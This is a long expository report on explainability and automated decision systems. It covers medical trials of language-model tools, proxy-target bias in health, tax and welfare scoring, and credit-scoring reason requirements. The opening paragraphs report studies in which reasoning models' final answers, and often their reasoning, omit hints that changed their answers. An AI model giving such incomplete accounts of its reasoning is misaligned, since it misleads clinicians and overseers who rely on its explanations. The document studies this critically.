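In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models trained to reason at length before answering, using general rather than medical questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young also searched by keyword and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the information, though a short answer will leave out most of the reasoning anyway. A clinician who sees only the final answer will therefore usually not learn about the hint.

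*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, a hint might lead the model to write down different facts about the patient, which might then lead to the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete but would still have helped produce the answer. The reverse mistake is also possible, since a model can mention a hint that had no influence. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal calculations to settle such cases, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had done so.

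How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on how the doctor uses the explanation. The clinician with the tonsillitis patient needed to know whether the patient was anaemic, and the explanation pointed to a blood result that settled the question, whether or not the model had relied on that result. But a doctor who reads ten sensible explanations and concludes that the model will weigh the same findings sensibly in the eleventh patient is assuming that the explanations are faithful. The evidence so far doesn't support that assumption, so confidence in the next answer has to come from testing the model's answers, as London argued for other opaque models.

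### Doctors and written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports the first well-known randomised trial of doctors using a language model. Fifty US doctors answered questions about written cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or with those sources alone. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it apparently missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

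*GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, published by the same group in 2025, tested decisions about treatment and further care instead of diagnosis. Among 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it. The doctors' written answers were marked against a scoring guide, so a fuller answer may earn more marks without leading to better treatment. Neither trial involved patients under the doctors' care.

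### The 2025 study at Penda Health

Penda's clinics in and around Nairobi rely mainly on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda had previously given them reminders based on simple decision trees. Together with other efforts to improve quality, the reminders raised adherence to treatment guidelines from the national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. But they covered only some common conditions, and the company wanted a tool that could advise on any patient.

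Penda's language model tool, AI Consult, originally gave advice when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in the background. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o along with Kenyan guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow shows a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

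*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The paper gives the total number of visits as 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without). The larger total appears to come from swapping two digits in the first group's count. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits and marked clinically meaningful errors.

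The paper gives the relative reduction in errors, r, and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, N. The error rate without the tool is then 1/(N × r). For diagnosis, this is 1/(18.1 × 0.16), or about 35 percent.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
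| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These rates cover the main period of the study, from March 2025. In the first month, when clinicians were still getting used to the tool, treatment errors fell by only 4.3 percent, which could be due to chance. Clinicians were leaving many red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from between 35 and 40 percent to 20 percent, while the comparison group stayed at about 40 percent. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, and a clinic that only installs the software would probably see a smaller benefit.

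The panel never saw the patients, so it judged their care from the notes. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and their notes were about a fifth longer by the end of the study. A fuller note can make the same care look better, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where this is most likely. The doctors on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They found treatment errors in 34 percent of the visits where the tool's final signal for treatment was green, so green does not reliably mean that the treatment is correct.

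OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, chose the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis, and its employees were among the paper's authors. The blinded panel and random assignment protect against some kinds of bias, but a favourable result from the model's own seller still needed an independent test of whether patients were healthier.

The study provided only weak evidence about patient outcomes. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of the patients in the tool group who answered a call were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients did not respond. Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them in the tool group, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases the tool had missed a problem, including a drug that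 is unsafe in early pregnancy. One patient died in each group. An infant in the tool group had low oxygen, and the model produced red warnings recommending oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the tool did not yet display warnings reliably.

### Testing the tool on patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the independent test of AI Consult in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the test one of the first randomised trials anywhere of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The investigators randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July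 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585.

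The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but it could not rule out a modest one. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent, which was optimistic. If the tool cut failures by 13 percent, as it cut treatment errors in the earlier study, a trial would need about 130,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool already, because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended.

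The results on clinicians' decisions are mixed. Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly or whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. The mixed results could also mean that the tool improved clinicians' notes more than their care. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

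Bad advice does not seem to be the main reason for the small effect. The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72 percent. As in the trial by Goh and colleagues, clinicians left much of what the model offered unused.

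Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If she had missed it, the child might still have seemed well 14 days later. This is a single case, and a longer trial could show how often this happens.

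The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the investigators held stock options in Penda. No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool, although the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that it did not regulate the product, so the main safeguard was the clinician, who could reject any suggestion. Software that orders tests or takes other steps by itself would lack that safeguard. Baydili and colleagues argue that such software needs strict limits on what it may do, auditable records, and a way to hand difficult cases to a person.

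## Scores that decide who gets care, aid or a tax audit

Health systems, insurers and governments also use models to ration resources such as places on care programmes, cash aid and tax inspectors' time. Several of these models predicted what they were trained to predict well but still picked out the wrong people, because the training target was a poor proxy for what their users cared about.

Suppose a health system cares about Y\*, the cost of the care a patient needs, but its records contain only Y, the cost of the care the patient gets. A model fitted to those records estimates the average Y among patients with characteristics x, which has two parts:

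E[Y | x] = E[Y\* | x] + E[Y − Y\* | x]

An out-of-sample test compares the model's output with Y, so a model can pass perfectly however large the second part is. If the second part were the same for everyone, it would do little harm, because the ranking of patients would not change. It does more harm when it differs between groups, as it did between hospitals for Epic's first sepsis model, whose target was a billing code.

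### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems buy scores to decide who should get one. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent for the programme, and asked doctors to consider many patients with lower scores.

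Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the model predicted costs, as it was designed to, about equally well for both groups. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic referral, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and more signs of poorly controlled illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less because they had less access to care.

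Suppose two patients, Ann and Beth, are equally ill and each need $12,000 of care a year. Ann gets all of it. Beth lives far from a clinic and can't take time off work, so she gets only 60 percent, or $7,200. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives Ann a score of $12,000 and Beth a score of $7,200. If the programme admits everyone above $10,000, only Ann gets in. Beth would qualify only if she were ill enough to need more than about $16,700 of care ($10,000 ÷ 0.6).

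Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the hospital's cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would rise to 46.5 percent without the bias, by repeatedly replacing the healthiest white patient above the cut-off with the sickest Black patient below it until the two were equally ill. No real model could quite achieve this, because it would have to predict perfectly how ill everyone was going to be. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent if it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, which was still far below 46.5 percent. The number of recorded illnesses is itself a proxy, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

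News reports identified the software as a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than expected from white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut this excess by 84 percent. That is a good response by the standards of this field, but the test used past records and does not show that hospitals later chose different patients.

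If Beth's doctor had asked why her score was low, the correct answer would have been that she had few appointments and small bills the previous year. The doctor might well have taken this as a sign of good health. Replacing the model with a simple formula would not have helped either, because any formula that predicts cost has the same fault. The researchers found the fault by comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. They needed data on race and illness to do this, but did not need to know how the model worked. London's standard, a test on the intended task, would have required such a comparison, because this model was meant to find patients who needed help.

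### Tax audits and the choice of target

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so it could not compare audit rates by race from its own files. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the chance that each taxpayer was Black, across 148 million tax returns for 2014. Because such estimates are imperfect, they calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and one likely to overstate it. They checked the results against about 2.5 million taxpayers who had stated their race on North Carolina's voter register. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others.

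About 70 percent of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that depends on their income and the number of children they support. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*, Black taxpayers make 21 percent of these claims and face 43 percent of the audits. An automated programme chose about three quarters of the claimants the IRS audited. The IRS keeps the programme's details secret so that taxpayers cannot manipulate their risk of an audit, but public documents show that it aims to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to, a narrower target than unpaid tax.

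To find out how much the target mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, in which inspectors had checked nearly every line of the return. They needed random audits because ordinary ones reveal errors only among people the existing system already flags. They trained their own models on the claimants in this sample and simulated audits under different targets. They also simulated perfect selection, as if the IRS knew in advance what every audit would find. Every simulation audited 1.45 percent of claimants overall.

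| How the IRS chooses credit claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, others | Average unpaid tax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest true overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Highest predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Highest true unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

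The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the actual gap, and predicting unpaid tax instead reversed it, because the two targets pick out different mistakes. People overclaim credits mainly by listing a child who does not qualify under complicated rules about who lives with whom, and Black claimants made this error more often than others (27 percent against 16 percent, on the lower estimate of the difference). The people who owe the most unpaid tax have substantial business income and hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit, and few of them are Black.

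Part of the gap came from errors in predicting overclaims rather than from targeting overclaims. In the simulation, Black claimants were audited at 2.6 times the rate of other claimants when the IRS selected returns by predicted overclaims, but at 1.9 times the rate when it selected them by true overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available data, such as child custody records, may be less informative about Black families.

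The IRS made its choice because it was under political pressure to reduce improper credit payments, and because it can check a claim about a child by post for about $23, while an audit of a return with substantial business income costs about $370. Under the wider target, the share of audited returns with such income would rise from 3 to 93 percent, which implies that the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. But the average audit would find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax, before subtracting amounts that are lost on appeal or never collected. So the higher cost is a weak argument against the change, unless the IRS can't hire enough trained examiners. A stronger objection is that the wider target would lead the IRS to audit other claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. People will disagree about whether that is fair, even if those audits find the most money.

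The researchers released their findings in January 2023. That May, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial work supported them. In September he said the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of people who claim this and certain other credits. This would spare many people an audit, but the ratio between the groups may not change unless the IRS also changes how it chooses whom to audit.

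If an audited parent had asked for a reason, the IRS could have truthfully said, for example, that custody records placed the child at another address. Many of the claims were in fact wrong. Even a legal right to such reasons would not have exposed the gap, because a single case doesn't show that the IRS looks harder for this kind of error than for hidden business income.

### The Dutch childcare benefit model

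In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model from 2013 to 2019 to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored childcare applications. The developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. They used the comparison to assign points to several dozen risk factors, and an application's score was the sum of its points. The tax authority suspended payments to families with the highest scores while an official examined their applications. The system gave the official no information about why a score was high.

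The model predicted whether an application was incorrect, which is a poor stand-in for whether it was fraudulent. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parents' own share of the fees, could make an application incorrect. Until late 2019 the authority applied the law so strictly that an official who found such an error could stop the benefit and demand back everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

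One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign citizens qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, so citizenship had some relevance. The Dutch data protection authority nevertheless found its use in the model unlawful and discriminatory. Its 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, concludes that a less intrusive use of personal data would have been enough. According to the report, the tax authority told the regulator in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits department admitted that the tax authority's earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reports that the regulator imposed a €2.75 million fine for this and other misuse of nationality data.

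The model's share of the harm is uncertain. Amnesty International calls it a small but important part of the scandal. From 2014 to 2019, officials reviewed about 92,000 applications that the model had selected, of which only about 26,000 were for childcare benefit. By mid-2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims of the childcare scandal. Even if each childcare review had harmed a different family, many victims must have come to the fraud investigators' attention in some other way, unless a large share of the claims were unfounded or dated from the model's first year. Officials also selected people by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

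Officials used the model to choose whom to examine, but the repayment rules made an examination financially ruinous. A model that identified incorrect applications perfectly would have sent more families with trivial errors through the same process.

In this case an explanation would have revealed one of the faults. An official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a high score could have objected, and a published list of risk factors would have let anyone object. Comparing outcomes by group would still have been necessary after the tax authority removed the factor, because other inputs can be correlated with nationality. But families most needed to know which document was missing so that they could send it, and that had nothing to do with the model.

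### The lawsuits over nH Predict

In the United States, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used a model called nH Predict to cut off care. The model estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Both patients had been in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. Members of another insurer, Humana, sued over the same tool a month later.

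*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*, from Becker's, summarises the main allegation, that the AI tool overrode doctors' decisions and led UnitedHealth to wrongly deny care. The company denies this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial*, also from Becker's, quotes a spokesperson who said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

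The prediction's influence on care depended on what staff had to do with it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats a claim by the news site STAT that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. For an average stay of 20 days, that margin would be about five hours. If the claim is true, the prediction largely determined the decision, whatever the company called it.

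The complaint also alleges that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. This rate is weak evidence of how many denials were wrong overall, because the plaintiffs say only about one patient in 500 appeals, and patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal. The tool may also have a proxy target. If its developers fitted it to the lengths of past stays, it predicts how long similar patients stayed, which depends partly on when their insurers stopped paying.

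None of these allegations has been tested at trial. In February 2025 the judge allowed some of the claims against UnitedHealth to proceed, and in March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, set a 14 September deadline for the plaintiffs to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action on behalf of all affected members. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence. The motions on class action status were still to come at that point.

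A patient could truthfully be told that people like her usually go home after 17 days, even if she still couldn't climb the stairs to her flat. The documents may be more useful, because they could show how often staff departed from the prediction and what happened to the patients whose cover ended on the predicted day.

### Cash aid in Togo

When COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people in Togo from earning a living, the government set up an emergency cash programme called Novissi. It had no up-to-date register of who was poor, and interviewing every household would have been slow and risky. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government chose recipients when it extended the programme to rural areas. The government used satellite images and survey data to identify the 100 poorest districts. Within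 them, a model estimated each person's standard of living from mobile phone records, such as patterns of calls and texts, and the programme paid those with the lowest estimates.

The researchers had trained the phone model on a survey of several thousand subscribers' living conditions, which were close to what the programme was meant to address. The main difference from the care-management score is that the score's developers used a figure already in the insurance claims. Living conditions were still an imperfect target, because the people who were poorest before the pandemic were not always the ones who lost most of their income in it.

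Aiken and colleagues measured errors of exclusion, in which a programme leaves out poor people. The phone model made 4 to 21 percent fewer of these errors than the location-based options the government had been considering. It would have made 9 to 35 percent more than methods that rely on a complete register of households, but Togo had no such register. The model was worth using because the better methods were unavailable, which would change once a country had a good register. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* reports that the researchers see the method as a complement to traditional ones when there is enough time and data. The phone model also cannot help people without phones.

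The researchers also checked for gaps between groups and did not find that the model wrongly excluded women more often than men. They could check because they had survey data to compare with the model's estimates. Telling a rejected applicant which of her calling habits had counted against her would not have shown whether the model was excluding too many people like her.

Accuracy probably declines as people's lives and habits change. In *Moving Targets* (2023), Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock studied the household questionnaires that many poor countries use to predict who is poor. Across six countries, the predictions' accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year, and governments typically update these models only every five to eight years. Phone habits may well change faster than what the questionnaires ask about, such as the material of a family's roof.

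People may also change their habits on purpose to improve their scores. Novissi was a short emergency programme, so applicants had little chance to learn which habits improved their scores, but a permanent programme would give them time and a reason to find out. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid people according to how they used their phones, and participants changed their behaviour to earn more (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). The researchers then built rules that gave less weight to habits that are easy to change. When participants knew how the payments worked, these rules predicted better than ordinary ones. A government could therefore publish its formula with less risk of manipulation, but it would have to give up some accurate inputs because they are easy to fake.

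## Credit scoring and the duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. Lenders could do this easily with scorecards, which add up points for a few facts about the applicant. Many lenders now use machine-learning models that are too complex for a person to follow, so they need a second method to produce the reasons. Two well-regarded methods can produce different main reasons for the same refusal.

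### From scorecards to machine learning

To build a scorecard, analysts divide each input into bands, such as under two years of credit history, two to five years, and longer. They fit a logistic regression to past loans and convert its weights into points. A common scale adds 20 points each time the odds of repayment double:

score = constant + 20 × log₂(odds of repayment)

An applicant with odds of repaying of 40 to 1 scores 20 points more than one with odds of 20 to 1. Because the points add up, a short credit history lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points, whatever their income or debt. Anyone who has the scorecard can see where an applicant lost points.

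Many machine-learning credit models use gradient-boosted trees, the method behind the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that this method accounted for 32 percent of the AI uses firms reported, more than any other. In such a model, the effect of a short credit history can depend on the applicant's debt, income and hundreds of other inputs. The model can therefore pick up risks that a scorecard misses, but unlike a scorecard, it does not give each fact about the applicant a fixed number of points.

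The gain in accuracy from a less explainable model can be small. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared predictions of default on more than nine million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. Replacing a logistic regression with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, raised the AUROC only from about 0.85 to about 0.86. Even so, many borrowers' predicted risk changed, and it was less likely to fall for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others.

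The researchers then simulated a market in which lenders set interest rates using each model. With the random forest, lenders approved slightly more people, and the gaps in approval between racial groups narrowed a little. But the gaps in interest rates widened, and rates varied more within each group. The researchers attribute these changes mainly to the model's flexibility, and only slightly to its ability to infer race from other inputs. If they are right, a lender could not prevent the wider gap just by stopping the model from inferring race. The data cover only mortgages that lenders had granted, so the researchers could not tell how rejected applicants would have repaid.

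Lenders' own records suggest larger benefits. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael used data from a US online lending platform to compare its model with a traditional one. The traditional model would have been 70 percent more likely to reject an applicant, and would have charged higher rates to those it approved. The people who gained most from the platform's model had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. The platform's model also used information that the traditional one lacked, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from machine learning.

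A study of a Chinese online lender is relevant to Zittrain's expectation that opaque models will fail when conditions change. In 2017 Chinese regulators tightened the rules on lending outside the banking system, and credit conditions worsened. Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that a machine-learning model using non-traditional data predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models after this shock. The study covers only one shock at one company over a few months, and the model's advantage was smaller for borrowers with longer credit histories.

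### The reasons US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and may not simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

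The law requires the lender to disclose the main reasons for the model's decision about an applicant, but not to explain why those factors predict default. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scorecard. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either one. A machine-learning model has no points to compare, so the lender has to find another way to divide the prediction among the factors.

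### Shapley values

Many firms use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In the 2024 survey, 64 percent of the firms that used AI applied a method based on it, and central banks use it to interpret forecasts. An input's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. v(S) is the model's prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

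Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 10 percent for a baseline applicant with ordinary debt and a long credit history. With high debt alone the risk is 16 percent, with a short history alone it is 12 percent, and with both it is 26 percent. The lender refuses an applicant who has both. There are only two orders in which to add the inputs, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes:

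Debt: ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (26 − 12) = 10 points

History: ½ × (12 − 10) + ½ × (26 − 16) = 6 points

The two values add up to 16 points, the whole gap between this applicant and the baseline, and debt is the main reason. High debt alone adds 6 points, and a short history alone adds 2. The other 8 points arise only when the two occur together, and the Shapley rule splits them equally. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the applicant's record shows that half of the 8 points came from her debt.

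The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares her with people who only just qualified, and who have long histories and debts nearly as high as hers. The model puts their risk at 15 percent. With her debt their risk would be 16 percent, with her history it would be 23 percent, and with both it would be 26 percent. Debt now gets 2 points and history gets 9.

Other versions of the method never combine one person's debt with another's history, because the result may describe someone who does not exist. They define v(S) as the average prediction among applicants who share the facts in S. Suppose that of every 100 applicants, 89 have neither problem, 9 have only high debt, 1 has only a short history and 1 has both. The average prediction is 10.7 percent for all applicants, 17 percent for those with high debt and 19 percent for those with short histories. Half of those with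 short histories also have high debt, so these versions treat a short history partly as a sign of high debt and give it more of the blame.

| What the lender compares the applicant with | Points for debt | Points for history |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debt and a long history | 10 | 6 |
| People who only just qualified | 2 | 9 |
| The average applicant, using the averages for people who share each fact | 6.6 | 8.6 |

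Every row uses the same model and applicant. Regulation B's commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who just passed, so the lender could probably defend either reason.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the applicant's facts that would have reversed the decision, without dividing up the prediction. If this lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15 percent, an ordinary level of debt would have brought the applicant's risk down to 12 percent and got her the loan, but a longer credit history would have left it at 16 percent. This explanation is more useful to someone who wants to apply again, but it still describes only the model. It is not evidence that paying off the debt would make her more likely to repay a new loan.

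### Testing the tools on credit models

A wrong explanation can look plausible, and a lender has no known correct answer to check it against. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, list the lack of a known correct answer among the main limits of post-hoc explanations. They add that explanations can misrepresent the model and can change drastically after a small change in the data.

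Researchers can still test whether the inputs a tool names have much effect on the model's output. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), Blattner, Stark and Spiess, working with the non-profit FinRegLab, tested tools from seven companies, along with free ones, on models that predicted default from credit bureau records. In one test, they changed the inputs a tool had named for a refused applicant and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they changed randomly chosen inputs.

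Some tools reliably identified influential inputs, even for complex models. But the tools varied in quality, none was best at every task, and different tools could identify different inputs for the same applicant. A lender can therefore use such a test to reject a bad tool, but may be left with several good ones that give different results.

The study also looked at ways to narrow gaps between groups. Lenders have traditionally tried dropping inputs that seem to cause a gap. Automated searches through many versions of a model narrowed the gaps with less loss of accuracy.

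In the Apple Card dispute, as with the tax audits, the reasons for individual decisions could not show whether there was a wider pattern. In 2019 a software developer complained that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined records of nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, could identify the factors behind the decisions customers had complained about, such as debts and credit histories. The regulator criticised the bank's poor communication with customers.

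### The consumer bureau's circulars

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that lenders may not use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them, which is difficult if good explanation tools give different results.

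The bureau's sample form lists common reasons for refusal. Under Circular 2023-03, a lender may not tick the nearest reason if the real one is missing. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of how she spends money, for instance, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should identify the spending that counted against her.

Circulars are guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular should first check its current status. The duty to give reasons applies whatever the circulars' status, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for complex models.

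### Two European rulings and the AI Act

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as decisions necessary for a contract. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, maintained that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company described its method in general terms but kept the weights of the inputs secret.

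In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the lender did not know how the score was calculated and the credit bureau had no duty to tell the applicant. The ruling depends on how the lender uses the score, just as the importance of nH Predict depended on what UnitedHealth required its staff to do with it. It may not cover a bureau if lenders treat its scores as one factor among many.

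In February 2025 the court ruled on what a person can ask for. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but they suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

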